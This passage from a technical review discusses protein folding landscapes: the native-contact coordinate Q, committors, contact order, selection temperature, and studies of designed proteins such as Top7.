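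folding time = t(n‡) exp{[F(n‡) − F(n_u)]/kT}.

Here n_u is the unfolded minimum, t(n) is the typical time the chain takes to leave one conformation in layer n, and n‡ is the bottleneck, the value of n that maximizes the whole expression. Because t(n) varies with n, the bottleneck need not be at the top of the barrier in F.

### What roughness does to the folding time

Roughness affects the folding time mainly through the prefactor t(n). At T_f = 1.6T_g, the escape-time formula for temperatures between T_g and 2T_g gives exp(0.72S₀/k), or about 4 × 10⁷ moves for the 60-residue protein. An exhaustive search of its compact conformations would take about 4 × 10¹⁰ moves. By this estimate, the traps slow folding far more than the barrier does, since a barrier of 3kT multiplies the folding time by only 20. Wolynes and colleagues suggest that the very large activation barriers found in many slow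 experiments mostly reflect temporary trapping. Trapping also bends the graph of the logarithm of the folding time against 1/T, which would be a straight line if the barrier and prefactor were constant.

The figure of 4 × 10⁷ moves is probably too high. Plotkin and Onuchic average the escape rates in a way that gives more weight to rare exits over low barriers, and their formula gives only about 13,000 moves for the same protein. Correlations between similar conformations lower the barriers further. In *Non-Markovian Configurational Diffusion and Reaction Coordinates for Protein Folding*, Plotkin and Wolynes find that the barrier around a typical trap at T_g is about a quarter of the entropy instead of all of it, which would mean a few hundred moves. The lattice chain studied by Socci and colleagues also suggests that only part of the roughness goes into the barriers. The roughness that best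 explained how the chain's diffusion slowed on cooling was ΔE² ≈ 15, while the variance of its energies was 22 to 51. The evidence for the exact formula is weak, however, because two other temperature laws fitted the same data about equally well.

These corrections weaken the argument that proteins need a funnel to fold in time. At a nanosecond per move, even an exhaustive search of the 4 × 10¹⁰ compact conformations would take under a minute. The search is this short because collapse has already excluded most conformations. Wolynes and colleagues count 10⁶⁰ for an uncollapsed chain of this length. For longer proteins, with compact entropies of 50k to 100k, Plotkin and Onuchic calculate that a search without a funnel would take 10⁵ to 10²⁷ years if energies are uncorrelated, but only a millisecond to three hours if they are correlated. They concede that some proteins might fold by diffusing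 over a nearly unbiased landscape with low barriers.

Their argument for a funnel seems stronger when based on proteins' tolerance of change than on folding speed, since real proteins usually keep their structure through moderate changes in temperature, acidity and sequence. In one of their calculations, the native state is 17 per cent deeper in energy than a random chain's best structure. Random changes that add 10 per cent to the variance of the contact energies leave the native state lowest in energy, and any new competitors closely resemble it. The same changes give a random chain a completely different ground state.

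### How far diffusion along Q is accurate

The diffusion equation assumes that the forces on Q don't depend on the chain's earlier motion. Plotkin and Wolynes point out that this is only approximately true. In lattice simulations, some chains cross the barrier in one pass while others wander back and forth over it, which suggests that Q is coupled to other motions with a wide range of speeds. Plotkin and Wolynes replaced the single diffusion coefficient with friction that depends on how fast Q changes, then looked for the dividing surface that chains recross least often. For a 27-unit chain, the corrected folding rate was 1.33 times the uncorrected rate, a small error for a theory that covers many orders of magnitude.

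Q was much worse at marking the transition state. About 70 per cent of the crossings were spread over 44 per cent of the distance in Q between the unfolded and native minima. Along a coordinate that also included the other motions, the spread was about 4 per cent. So a coordinate can predict the folding time well even when no single value of it separates chains that will fold from chains that will unfold. Plotkin and Wolynes also doubt that their linear treatment of Q holds at or below T_g, where the chain visits too few conformations.

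### Where one number stops being enough

Each layer has its own glass temperature, T_g(n) = √(ΔE(n)²/(2kS₀(n))). As the chain folds, S₀(n) shrinks. If ΔE(n)² shrinks more slowly, T_g(n) rises and may exceed the actual temperature before the chain reaches the native state. After that, the chain moves among a few particular conformations. For a protein at T_f with r = 1.6, T_g(n) reaches the actual temperature when the ratio of ΔE² to S₀ has grown by a factor of 1.6² = 2.56.

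Bryngelson and colleagues distinguish five folding scenarios, according to whether there is a barrier and where the chain freezes:

| Scenario | Minima of F | Where the chain freezes | What one coordinate can predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0A | One, near the native state | Nowhere | The whole descent |
| 0B | One, near the native state | On the way down | The early descent only |
| I | Two | Nowhere | The folding time and the bottleneck |
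| IIA | Two | After the barrier | The barrier crossing, but not the last steps |
| IIB | Two | Before the top of the barrier | Neither the folding time nor the bottleneck |

In scenario I, the molecules cross the barrier by many routes and the unfolded population decays at a single rate. A mutation that leaves the native structure intact usually changes this rate by a few factors of two at most. Scenario IIA is nearly as simple if the last steps are quick. From a lattice simulation, Wolynes and colleagues estimate that a fast-folding 60-residue helical protein has its bottleneck at a Q of about 0.6 and its freezing point at 0.71. In the simulation by Socci and colleagues, a chain that had crossed the barrier finished folding in only about 3 per cent of the average folding time, so the folding time could be predicted from Q without describing the final steps. Intermediates that form this late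 depend heavily on the sequence, and replacing a single amino acid in the electron-carrying protein cytochrome c can make them disappear.

The one-number description fails outright in scenario IIB because only a few routes through the bottleneck are open. Each has its own transition state, and the folding time depends on which route a molecule takes. An experimenter would also see the clearest folding pathways in this scenario, which Bryngelson and colleagues call a great irony because these proteins would hardly fold at all.

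In scenario 0B, the one-coordinate description fails partway through folding. The chain moves downhill quickly at first and then freezes, so different molecules get stuck in different conformations and finish folding at different rates. Some of the two-letter lattice chains seem to fold like this near T = 1.0, but at T = 1.26 they have a small barrier.

However, a protein can fold at several rates without freezing. Chymotrypsin inhibitor 2, a protein of 83 amino acids, folds at three rates. 77 per cent of its molecules fold with a time constant of 0.02 seconds, and the rest with time constants of 43 or 500 seconds. The difference comes from proline, an amino acid whose link to its neighbour has two forms. The slow molecules start with at least one proline in the wrong form. Switching between the forms is very slow, and an enzyme that speeds it up accelerates only the slow phases. The landscape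 on either side of this switch may be smooth. Q alone is not enough here because two molecules with the same Q can have their prolines in different forms, so the description needs one extra variable to record the form.

The scenario depends on the conditions as well as the sequence. Bryngelson and colleagues tentatively assign lysozyme to scenario I when cold unfolds it and to scenario II near its high-temperature transition, where experiments suggest several parallel routes. After the first 100 milliseconds of refolding there, the chain contains more helix than the native state, so it must lose some. Cytochrome c folds in about 15 milliseconds under conditions that keep its iron-containing group from binding the wrong amino acids. Collapse alone takes 12 milliseconds, so there seems to be little or no barrier. At pH 6.2 it takes seconds and folds at several rates, because many of its molecules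 first collapse into a misfolded structure.

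## Tests of the fraction of native contacts as a description

So far the case for a single coordinate has rested mainly on formulas and lattice chains. Simulations that include every atom of the protein and the surrounding water are a harder test, because they aren't built to favour native contacts. In the early 2010s, David Shaw's research group used a purpose-built computer, Anton, to simulate small proteins folding and unfolding repeatedly. Several of the tests below, including some from 2026, use these simulations, so they aren't fully independent of one another.

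### Locating the transition state

Best and colleagues analysed nine of these proteins, with 20 to 80 amino acids and folding times from microseconds to milliseconds. They first picked out the transition paths, the short stretches in which a chain crosses directly between the unfolded and folded valleys. They then calculated how likely a chain with a given Q is to be on such a path. By Bayes' theorem,

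P(TP|Q) = P(Q|TP) P(TP) / P(Q),

where P(TP) is the fraction of all time that the chain spends on transition paths, P(Q|TP) is the distribution of Q on those paths, and P(Q) is its distribution over the whole simulation.

This probability can't exceed 0.5 if the chain moves diffusively, with no memory of its earlier motion. Suppose that a chain in some conformation has a probability p of folding before it unfolds. Diffusive motion at equilibrium looks the same run backwards, so p is also the probability that the chain was last in the folded state. The chain is on a transition path if it came from one state and is heading for the other, which has a probability of

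(1 − p)p + p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p).

The largest value of P(TP|Q) is 0.5, at p = 0.5, where the chain is in the transition state ensemble. A poor coordinate gives a much lower value. If half the chains at some Q were certain to fold next and the other half certain to unfold, the average p would be 0.5, but P(TP|Q) would be zero.

In an all-atom simulation of a variant of protein G, a small bacterial protein, P(TP|Q) peaked at about 0.45. Best and colleagues compared this with a peak of about 0.46 in a Gō model of protein G, a simplified simulation in which only native contacts attract, so that the landscape is funneled by construction. If the average p at the peak is 0.5, then p varies among conformations there with a standard deviation of about 0.16 in the all-atom simulation and 0.14 in the Gō model. Q therefore describes the all-atom simulation nearly as well as it describes the Gō model.

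The other eight proteins also had sharp peaks near 0.5. Some peaks were above 0.5, but those estimates came from few transition paths and were very uncertain. Memory in the chain's motion could also have raised them, since *Non-Markovianity increases transition path probability* (2025) finds that it increases this probability. A peak near 0.5 is therefore somewhat weaker evidence for Q than the simple ceiling suggests. The choice of proteins may also have slightly favored Q, because Best and colleagues included only proteins that showed a barrier along Q.

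### Do non-native contacts matter?

Q could locate the transition state even if a particular wrong contact formed on every transition path. Best and colleagues therefore ran two more tests on individual contacts.

The first test compared how long each contact lasts on transition paths with how long it lasts in the unfolded state. A contact began when two non-hydrogen atoms came within 3.5 ångströms and ended only when the nearest pair was more than 8 ångströms apart, which kept brief fluctuations from counting as breaks. Native contacts tended to last longer on transition paths, but non-native contacts did not, and their distribution was much like that of a control made from random stretches of the unfolded simulation. Nearly all of the few non-native contacts that did last longer were within a few positions of a native contact along the sequence.

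The second test excluded the folded state and measured how likely a chain is to be on a transition path, given that a certain contact is present. It can detect a contact that forms more often than usual, even if it lasts no longer. Native contacts again gave the highest values, but not all of them were informative. One hairpin in the protein G variant is already mostly formed in the unfolded state, so its presence doesn't indicate that the chain is about to fold. Non-native contacts close to native ones also scored well, including in the Gō model. Non-native pairs only repel each other in that model, so geometry is enough to explain their scores.

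The clear exception was α3D, a designed protein made of three helices. Its helices often pack out of register, shifted along their length, because each has a repeating sequence that fits almost as well in the shifted position. Best and colleagues suggest that the designers selected for a stable structure but not against competing ones. λ-repressor, a natural protein, showed a similar pattern of shifted helices. P(TP|Q) for α3D still had a sharp peak near 0.5, so Q can evidently identify the transition state of a protein whose nonnative contacts matter, although it doesn't measure those contacts.

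The unfolded chains were compact enough to have many chances to form non-native contacts. For almost all the proteins, their average radius was at most about 10 per cent larger than the native state's. But the tests address only which contacts help determine whether a chain folds. Best and colleagues acknowledge that non-native contacts may still slow folding by creating traps or raising the barrier.

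Gin, Garrahan and Geissler (2008), in *The limited role of non-native contacts in folding pathways*, reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler chain and far more sequences. They generated hundreds of thousands of sequences that fold into the same 48-unit structure on a cubic lattice. For samples of these, they recorded the order in which native contacts form permanently, then repeated the simulations with all non-native contact energies set to zero. In their examples, the orders for the same sequence with and without these energies had an overlap of about 0.9, where 1 means identical, while the orders for different sequences overlapped by about 0.2 or less.

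Slow-folding sequences gave the same result as fast ones. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that non-native contacts are unimportant because evolution has removed the harmful ones. But Gin and colleagues recorded only successful folding, so their measure leaves out time spent in traps. Their results also show a limitation of Q. Sequences with the same native contacts can form them in quite different orders, because the contacts differ in strength. When all native contacts had the same energy, the preference for a particular order disappeared.

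### Motion along Q

A coordinate that locates the transition state should also help predict how fast a protein folds. Zheng and Best (2015), in *Reduction of All-Atom Protein Folding Dynamics to One-Dimensional Diffusion*, modelled the folding of ten small proteins in all-atom simulations as diffusion along Q alone. The models reproduced the folding rates and, except for NuG2, the durations of the transition paths. NuG2, the protein G variant, needed a modified Q.

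Best and Hummer reported in 2010 that the diffusion coefficient is almost independent of Q, which would make the description even shorter. Two analyses from 2026 suggest that this isn't true in general. *Position-dependent friction in protein folding from a GLE* (Salem, Tepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that friction along Q in villin, a protein fragment that folds in microseconds, is about three times as high in the folded state as in the unfolded state. In a short helix of nine alanines, followed along a different coordinate, the increase was only about 15 per cent. Salem and colleagues suggest that friction rises more in villin because its helices must also pack together, which involves making and breaking many hydrogen bonds at once.

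Tepper, Héry and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction-Coordinate-Dependent Non-Markovian Friction Governs Protein-Folding Dynamics*, examined villin and five other proteins from the Shaw simulations. They modeled friction with memory, meaning that the drag on Q depends on its recent motion as well as its present speed. This memory arises because the atoms not included in Q take time to adjust. The slower component of the memory lasted from 1.4 to 54 nanoseconds, depending on the protein, and was usually strongest in the folded state. The exception was λ-repressor, where the friction hardly varied along Q.

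Tepper and colleagues then simulated motion along Q with these friction curves and an effective mass that also varied with Q. For most of the proteins, the average times to cross the barrier agreed well with those in the all-atom simulations. The match was better than with a model that used constant mass and the same memory at every Q for villin, the WW domain and Trp-cage, about as good for α3D and protein G, and slightly worse for λ-repressor. Letting only the mass vary worked almost as well as letting both vary.

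All the models use Q as the coordinate, so these results don't undermine that choice, but they do make the description longer. One diffusion coefficient may be enough for a rough folding time, but an accurate account of the motion requires a free-energy curve, a mass curve, and friction curves with their memory times. Tepper and colleagues caution that fitting a memoryless model to motion with memory can produce variations in friction that aren't real.

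### Comparison with the committor

The main alternative to Q is the committor, the probability p that a chain in a given conformation folds before it unfolds. Conformations with a committor of 0.5 define the transition state ensemble, so for a protein with a single barrier, the committor is the standard for judging any other coordinate.

In simulations of two such proteins, the signalling domain c-src SH3 and chymotrypsin inhibitor 2, 100 runs were started from each of 2,400 conformations per protein. The fraction of runs that reached the folded state before the unfolded state gave an estimate of each conformation's committor. At the top of the barrier along Q, the average committor was close to 0.5, although individual conformations could be well above or below that.

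The comparison also used φ-values, which experimenters obtain by changing an amino acid so that it loses some of its native contacts. The φ-value is the loss of stability in the transition state divided by the loss in the native state. It is near 1 if the contacts have already formed in the transition state and near 0 if they haven't. The φ-values from Q and from the committor had a correlation of about 0.90 for SH3 and 0.95 for the inhibitor, though those from Q were slightly too low. For SH3, the correlation with measured φ-values was 0.70 for the committor and 0.65 for Q.

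Both proteins were simulated with Gō models, so these figures apply to a landscape without energetic conflict. Nymeyer, Socci and Onuchic showed in 2000 that structural coordinates such as Q predict the transition state well when the landscape is strongly funneled and fail when it is frustrated. The theory predicts this, so Q's success in the all-atom simulations is also indirect evidence that those landscapes are funneled.

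Even on a perfect funnel, Q can be insufficient. A designed protein with three identical ankyrin repeats has a broad barrier, from Q of about 0.3 to 0.7, because it can start folding from either end, and one of the two routes has an intermediate and therefore two barriers. Counting the native contacts in each half of the chain separately reveals these routes. Cyanovirin-N, an antiviral protein with two similar domains, also folds through an intermediate when simulated without its disulphide bonds. Describing its folding requires counting the contacts within each domain and those between the domains separately.

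Supporters of Q point out that the committor does badly on the same two proteins. In cyanovirin-N, conformations with a committor of 0.5 are mostly in the intermediate, from which the chain is about equally likely to fold or unfold. Few are the real transition states on either side of the intermediate, which have higher or lower values. In the repeat protein, the committor misses the second barrier on one of the routes. Supporters of Q also object that the committor takes an enormous amount of computation, that a small error in the folding temperature shifts it, and that nobody can measure it in a laboratory, because that would mean restarting a molecule many times from exactly the same conformation.

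Krivov argues in *Protein Folding Free Energy Landscape along the Committor* that diffusion on a free-energy curve is quantitatively accurate only along an optimally chosen coordinate, which is the committor. *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* (2026) also calls the committor optimal, because it identifies the transition state and determines the rate. This claim applies to transitions between two long-lived states. A protein with an intermediate could have a separate committor for each barrier, which would answer the objection from cyanovirin-N. But researchers would first have to find the intermediate, and in these simulations they found it using structural coordinates.

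The objection about computing time is now weaker, because neural networks and other flexible functions can approximate the committor without hundreds of runs from every conformation. *From Atoms to Dynamics* (2025) learned it from atomic coordinates for Trp-cage, a protein of 20 amino acids. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) did so for chignolin, which has ten amino acids, in a simulation with 6,468 atoms, most of them in the water. It still used Q to define the folded state (at least 0.8) and the unfolded state (at most 0.2).

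A learned committor gives a single number, but computing it takes a complicated function of many atomic positions, so it isn't a short description. *Navigating committor landscape of biomolecules with a general pairwise interaction model* (2026) shortened the function for chignolin to a weighted sum of seven distances between atoms. It also found two kinds of transition state, one in which unfolding begins with a broken hydrogen bond and one in which it begins with a bend in the backbone. The committor alone doesn't distinguish them, because it is close to 0.5 for both. For simple folders, Q is slightly less accurate than the committor, but anyone can write down its formula from the native structure.

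### Evidence against Q

Q is often a poor coordinate in lattice simulations, as Du, Pande and colleagues found in *On the transition coordinate for protein folding* (1998). Best and colleagues suspected that this is because lattice chains can make only restricted moves, which can leave a chain many steps from the native state even when its Q is high, but they had not tested this idea. However, Q predicted the folding time well for the lattice chain that Socci and colleagues studied.

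*A simple theory of protein folding kinetics* (Pande, 2010) raises a more fundamental objection. In Pande's model, a collapsed chain changing from one structure to another first breaks every contact the two don't share. A misfolded chain can keep its native contacts when it changes to the native state, but has to break most of them to reach another misfolded structure. If non-native contacts also attract, misfolded structures therefore turn into the native state more easily than into one another, and the native state becomes a hub through which most other changes pass.

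Pande gives two numerical examples. With attraction between non-native pairs, one misfolded conformation folds 50 times as fast as it switches to another misfolded group. Without this attraction, as in many Gō models, switching is 100 times faster than folding. Pande expected real proteins to behave like the first example, based on published estimates of contact energies. A single coordinate such as the number of native contacts would then be misleading, because using one assumes that unfolded chains mix quickly.

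If Pande is right, conformations with equal Q are not interchangeable, which removes one of the main reasons for trusting Q. Q might still predict the folding time, because in Pande's model all the misfolded groups fold at about the same rate, so the unfolded population decays at a single rate even without mixing. The model probably makes switching look too slow, because it requires a chain to break all the unshared contacts before forming new ones, while a real chain can rearrange one part at a time. Zheng and Best's models reproduced both the folding rates and how Q spreads out over time, which is evidence against very slow mixing in the small proteins they studied, but weaker evidence against it in larger ones.

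*Even with nonnative interactions* reports that related proteins fold in similar ways even when their transition states contain non-native interactions. It also compares its experimental measurements with the Shaw simulations of the protein G variant. The observed transition state has four strands in place, but only 5 of 27 simulated transition paths reproduced it. So although the value of 0.45 for this protein shows that Q describes the simulation well, the simulated transition state may differ from the real one.

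*Decoding How Proteins Fold* (2025) argues that folding can't be represented in one dimension because many kinds of force act together. This argument seems weak without a test, since many forces act in every simulation where Q worked. Whether Q works depends on whether the effects of those forces average out at a given value of Q.

### Contact order

Q tracks one protein as it folds, but it can't explain why some proteins fold faster than others. The native contacts themselves hold part of the answer. Plaxco, Simons and Baker (1998), in *Contact Order, Transition State Placement and the Refolding Rates*, defined the relative contact order as

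CO = (1/LN) Σ ΔS,

where L is the length of the chain, N is the number of native contacts, and ΔS is the distance along the sequence between the two amino acids in a contact. The invented hairpin of fourteen amino acids has contacts between partners 13, 11, 9, 7 and 5 places apart. The average is 9, so its contact order is 9/14, or 0.64. A protein made of helices has a much lower value, because most of its contacts are between near neighbours.

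Across 12 small proteins with different structures, the correlation between contact order and the logarithm of the folding rate had a magnitude of 0.81. Proteins whose contacts were farther apart along the chain folded more slowly. The probability of a correlation this strong arising by chance was about 0.001. Stability and chain length, which many theories had predicted would matter, had correlations of only 0.13 and 0.20, neither significant. Plaxco and colleagues called the results preliminary because they covered so few proteins.

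Native-state contact order accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the logarithm of the folding rate. That is a lot for such a crude measure, because the fastest simple proteins fold a million times faster than the slowest (Plaxco, Simons and colleagues, 2000, *Topology, Stability, Sequence, and Length*). Paci, Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues (2005, *Transition State Contact Orders Correlate with Protein Folding Rates*) used measured φ-values to reconstruct the transition states of ten proteins. The contact order of the transition state predicted the folding rate about as well as the native state's did.

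Distant contacts probably slow folding because they close long loops, which reduces the chain's entropy more and raises the barrier. If deep traps controlled the rate, it would depend on the details of each sequence, and an average over the native structure should predict little. The correlation therefore fits a landscape with few serious conflicts. It still leaves a third of the variation unexplained, and contact order can't account for the effect of a mutation that changes the rate but not the structure. Plaxco and colleagues note that minor changes in sequence can alter the folding rate dramatically.

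### The cost of the contact map

Q is a single number, but computing it requires the native contact map, the full list of native contacts. The length of this list depends on the cut-off. *FlashSchNet* (2026), which describes a method for simulating simplified proteins, requires the two amino acids in a contact to be at least three places apart in the sequence, which leaves 97 × 98/2 = 4,753 candidate pairs in a chain of 100.

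Suppose that 250 of these pairs are native contacts, a plausible round number for a compact protein. The number of ways to choose 250 pairs from 4,753 is about 2¹⁴⁰⁸, so a map takes about 1,400 bits if every choice is equally likely. The estimate isn't very sensitive to the assumed number of contacts:

| What is specified, for 100 amino acids | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| One value of Q, with 250 native contacts | 8 |
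| The amino acid sequence | 432 |
| A map with 150 native contacts | 960 |
| A map with 250 native contacts | 1,400 |
| A map with 300 native contacts | 1,600 |
| A separate yes or no for every pair | 4,753 |

The map is thus about 175 times as long as the number that depends on it. Real maps need fewer bits because contacts aren't scattered at random. Helices and paired strands produce regular bands of contacts, and many combinations of contacts are physically impossible. The sequence gives another upper limit on the bits needed, since it determines the native state and takes only 432 bits (100 choices among 20 amino acids). Getting the map from the sequence requires a structure predictor, which is itself very large, but the same predictor works for many proteins.

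Specifying the map of native contacts adds little to the description of a long simulation. If a full conformation takes 100 bits, as in the simplest version of Levinthal's estimate, replacing it with Q saves about 92 bits per snapshot. After 16 snapshots, the total saving exceeds the number of bits needed to specify the map, though Q preserves much less information about each snapshot. The map is a greater limitation for prediction, because it must be known before Q can describe any folding.

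Reconstructing a protein's shape from Q takes still more information. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence*, trained a neural network called FoldScape on about a million conformations from 10,000 protein sequences. Given a sequence and a value of Q, it generates various backbone shapes. Its shapes covered a median of 72 per cent of the range of Q, compared with 5 per cent for repeated runs of the structure predictor AlphaFold 3. FoldScape doesn't provide independent evidence that native contacts control folding, because its folding examples come from Gō-type simulations, in which only native contacts attract.

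## Where the funnel comes from: natural selection or the physics of foldable chains

The number of native contacts is a good coordinate when the landscape is funneled, and the usual explanation for the funnel is that evolution selected sequences with few conflicting interactions. This leaves unclear which trait evolution selected for, because a smooth energy landscape doesn't in itself help an organism. Organisms do benefit from proteins that stay folded, fold quickly or don't clump together, and selection for any of these traits might also have made the landscape smooth. The distinction between what is selected for and what results matters for neural networks, because ordinary training doesn't aim for an easily described result either.

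### What evolution might act on

Stability is the most obvious target of selection, since most proteins work only when folded. Baker (2019), in *What has de novo protein design taught us about protein folding*, explains why a very stable native state should produce a funnel by itself. Each hydrogen bond or close contact contributes only about 1 kT, so a stable protein needs many of them to favour the same structure. Conformations close to the native one keep some of these contacts, so they also have fairly low energies. A very different structure would need its own large set of favourable contacts, which is unlikely to arise by chance.

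Selection for fast folding would act on traps more directly. A protein that folds slowly is exposed for longer to enzymes that cut up unfolded chains and has more time to stick to other proteins.

Selection against aggregation (clumping) would remove stable, partly folded forms, because these expose oily patches that the native state buries. The result would be cooperative folding, in which nearly every molecule is either fully folded or fully unfolded. A funneled landscape doesn't guarantee cooperative folding, since it may lead reliably to the native state while molecules still collect in partly folded forms along the way.

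There are thus three possible explanations for smooth landscapes, and they make different predictions about proteins that evolution has not shaped:

| Explanation | A protein designed only for stability | A random chain that happens to fold |
|---|---|---|
| Direct selection: evolution removed traps and partly folded forms | Has traps or several folding phases | Has traps or several folding phases |
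| By-product: evolution selected stability, and smoothness followed | Folds smoothly | Folds smoothly only if it is quite stable |
| Abundance: most chains that fold at all fold smoothly | Folds smoothly | Usually folds smoothly, even if barely stable |

### The selection temperature

In 2014 Faruck Morcos, Wolynes and colleagues estimated how strongly evolution has favoured low-energy native states. They treated the sequences in a protein family much as the random energy model treats the conformations of a chain. If folding is all that matters, the probability of finding sequence S in the family is

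P(S) = exp[−E(S)/kT_sel] / Z,

where E(S) is the energy of S in the family's native structure, measured from the average energy of its misfolded compact conformations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The selection temperature, T_sel, expresses how strict evolution has been. At a high T_sel almost any sequence is acceptable, while at a low T_sel only sequences with a very stable native state survive.

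*The physical and evolutionary energy landscapes of devolved protein sequences* (Jaafari, Bueno and colleagues, 2024) describes how to calculate kT_sel. A statistical method called direct coupling analysis learns from a family's aligned sequences which amino acids occur at each position and which positions change together. It then assigns any sequence a probability of belonging to the family. AWSEM, a simplified physical model with three particles per amino acid, gives the sequence's energy in the native structure. The researchers calculate both for natural sequences and for shuffled copies of them. kT_sel is the drop in energy from shuffled to natural sequences, divided by the rise in the logarithm of the probability.

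The formulas of the random energy model connect T_sel to the ratio T_f/T_g. Assume that shuffled sequences placed in the native structure have the same spread of energies as the misfolded conformations of one sequence, with mean Ē and standard deviation ΔE. Selection at T_sel then gives a typical native energy of ΔE²/(kT_sel) below the mean, which is the energy gap δE. Substituting this into the earlier formula for the gap gives

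(T_f/T_g)² = 2T_f/T_sel − 1.

If T_sel equals T_f, then T_f also equals T_g, so the native state is stable but the chain freezes at the temperature at which it could fold. If T_sel is lower than T_f, then T_f is above T_g and the landscape is funneled. Wolynes makes this distinction in *From eons to seconds, proteins exploit the same forces* (2014), Rice University's account of the work.

Morcos and colleagues studied eight families with more than 4,500 sequences each. T_sel ranged from 50 to 130 K, averaged about 110 K, and was always below the folding temperature. For a protein that folds at 350 K, a T_sel of 110 K implies a T_f/T_g of 2.3. Jaafari and colleagues examined 24 families and found an average T_sel of only 24 K, with T_f/T_g between 3.5 and 6. At least part of the difference comes from a new weighting of the terms in AWSEM, since recalculating the earlier families with the new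 weights made them look more funneled too. Older methods gave ratios between 1.1 and 1.9. The evidence that T_f exceeds T_g is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

The method is also somewhat circular, because AWSEM's developers fitted its parameters to make natural proteins minimally frustrated. Using a single T_sel means assuming that selection has been equally strict throughout a family's history. *Out-of-equilibrium selection pressure enhances inference from protein sequence data* (2026) drops this assumption in a toy model where the selection temperature switches back and forth between two values.

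A low selection temperature doesn't show that evolution selected smoothness itself. The calculation assumes that sequences survive according to their native energy, which amounts to selection for stability, and the funnel then follows from the formula. Yan and Wang (2019), in *Superfunneled Energy Landscape of Protein Evolution*, measure how easily a chain can reach its native state by

Λ = √(k/2S₀) × δE/ΔE, with T_f/T_g = Λ + √(Λ² − 1).

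In the notation used here, Λ is T_g/T_sel. The by-product explanation can then be put mathematically: ΔE and S₀ hardly vary among sequences of the same composition, so a deeper native state is automatically easier to reach.

Jaafari and colleagues also looked at what happens when selection stops. Pseudogenes are disused gene copies that no longer produce protein, so they accumulate mutations whether or not the protein they once encoded could still fold. The 78 human pseudogenes in the study differed from their working parent genes at 17 per cent of positions on average. All scored as less typical family members than their parents in direct coupling analysis, and about 70 per cent scored as more frustrated in AWSEM. Most were also more frustrated than working natural sequences that differ from the parent by the same amount, so selection seems to keep frustration low. But frustration would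 also rise if the only selection lost were selection for stability.

### Natural structures with designed sequences

Designed proteins allow a more direct test, because a designer can optimise stability and ignore folding. Scalley-Kim and Baker (2004), in *Characterization of the Folding Energy Landscapes of Computer Generated Proteins*, studied four small proteins with natural structures but new sequences chosen by a computer. The program started from random amino acids on the natural backbone and tried about a million changes, mostly keeping those that lowered the energy. Three of the new sequences were on average 35 per cent identical to the natural ones, and the fourth, for the SH3 domain, was 52 per cent identical.

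Scalley-Kim and Baker compared folding rates in two ways. The rates without denaturant (a chemical that unfolds proteins) are the more natural ones, but they depend on how stable each protein is. Adding denaturant until the folded and unfolded states are equally stable removes this difference. All rates are per second:

| Protein | No denaturant: natural | No denaturant: redesigned | Equal stability: natural | Equal stability: redesigned |
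|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acylphosphatase | 0.2 | 22,000 | 0.00089 | 26.4 |
| Procarboxypeptidase | 408 | 51,000 | 34.9 | 13.8 |
| Protein L | 60.6 | 555 | 0.3 | 52.3 |
| src SH3 | 56.7 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 15.6 |

Three of the four redesigned proteins folded faster by each measure, though not the same three. Redesigned acylphosphatase folded about 100,000 times as fast as the natural protein without denaturant and 30,000 times as fast at equal stability. The paper's text reports a thousandfold speed-up for procarboxypeptidase, but the rates in the paper's table differ by a factor of 125. Some of the rates without denaturant were extrapolated a long way because the proteins folded too fast for the instrument to measure.

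Evolution evidently hasn't made these proteins fold as fast as they can. Scalley-Kim and Baker suggest that it may have slowed their folding indirectly. The design program tends to add extra oily amino acids around the edge of the core, which probably stabilise partly folded shapes and lower the barrier to folding. Natural proteins have fewer of these amino acids and more water-loving groups in the interior, perhaps because evolution selected against aggregation and in favour of one well-defined folded state. Most of the redesigned proteins also unfolded faster than their natural counterparts, so evolution may have favoured a high barrier to unfolding.

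Plaxco and colleagues argue that smooth landscapes are common among stable folders, whatever their origin. They studied two designed versions of the homeodomain, a three-helix structure. Each had 51 amino acids, as few as 12 of which matched the closest natural relative, and a computer had optimised only their thermodynamic properties. Both folded at least as fast as that relative, which folds at a rate of 35,000 per second.

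Baker notes that protein assemblies behave similarly. Icosahedral cages with 120 designed subunits form within minutes of mixing, with little sign of traps. But his argument for the by-product explanation has two weaknesses. A substantial share of new designs can't be produced in cells or don't dissolve, and some of these may fail because they can't reach their native state. Designers also usually run structure predictions on a sequence before making it, to check that its lowest-energy conformations lie near the target. This check filters out sequences with strong competing structures, so it selects for a funnel even though the energy calculation that produced the sequence does not.

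### Top7

The four redesigned proteins had new sequences but natural backbones, so their overall shapes may still have been products of evolution. Baker's laboratory designed both the sequence and the fold of Top7, and nobody had seen that fold in nature, so neither came from evolution. The crystal structure matched the design to within 1.2 ångströms on average.

Top7 reaches its intended structure, but by a complicated route. Scalley-Kim and Baker found a single folding phase at high concentrations of denaturant. Below a certain concentration they found two, with rates of about 6 and 0.8 per second, and neither became faster as they removed more denaturant. Natural proteins of this size normally keep folding faster as the denaturant concentration falls. The rates didn't change when the protein was about four times as concentrated, so molecules sticking to one another probably weren't the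 cause of this behaviour.

*The highly cooperative folding of small naturally occurring proteins* (2007) reports further measurements of Top7, which folds in at least three phases. One non-native conformation is stable at equilibrium, and several fragments stay folded on their own. The paper concludes that cooperative folding and smooth landscapes come from natural selection and are not general properties of chains with a unique stable structure.

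This is the best evidence for direct selection, but it comes from one protein that differs from natural ones in several ways. Top7's stability is about 23kT, compared with 5 to 9kT for the natural proteins in the table. If every part of a protein is very stable, partly folded forms may be stable too. But redesigned procarboxypeptidase is almost as stable, at about 20kT, and a model with only a folded and an unfolded state fits its measured rates. High stability alone therefore probably doesn't explain Top7's behaviour, although the redesigned procarboxypeptidase folds so fast that the instrument could have missed extra phases.

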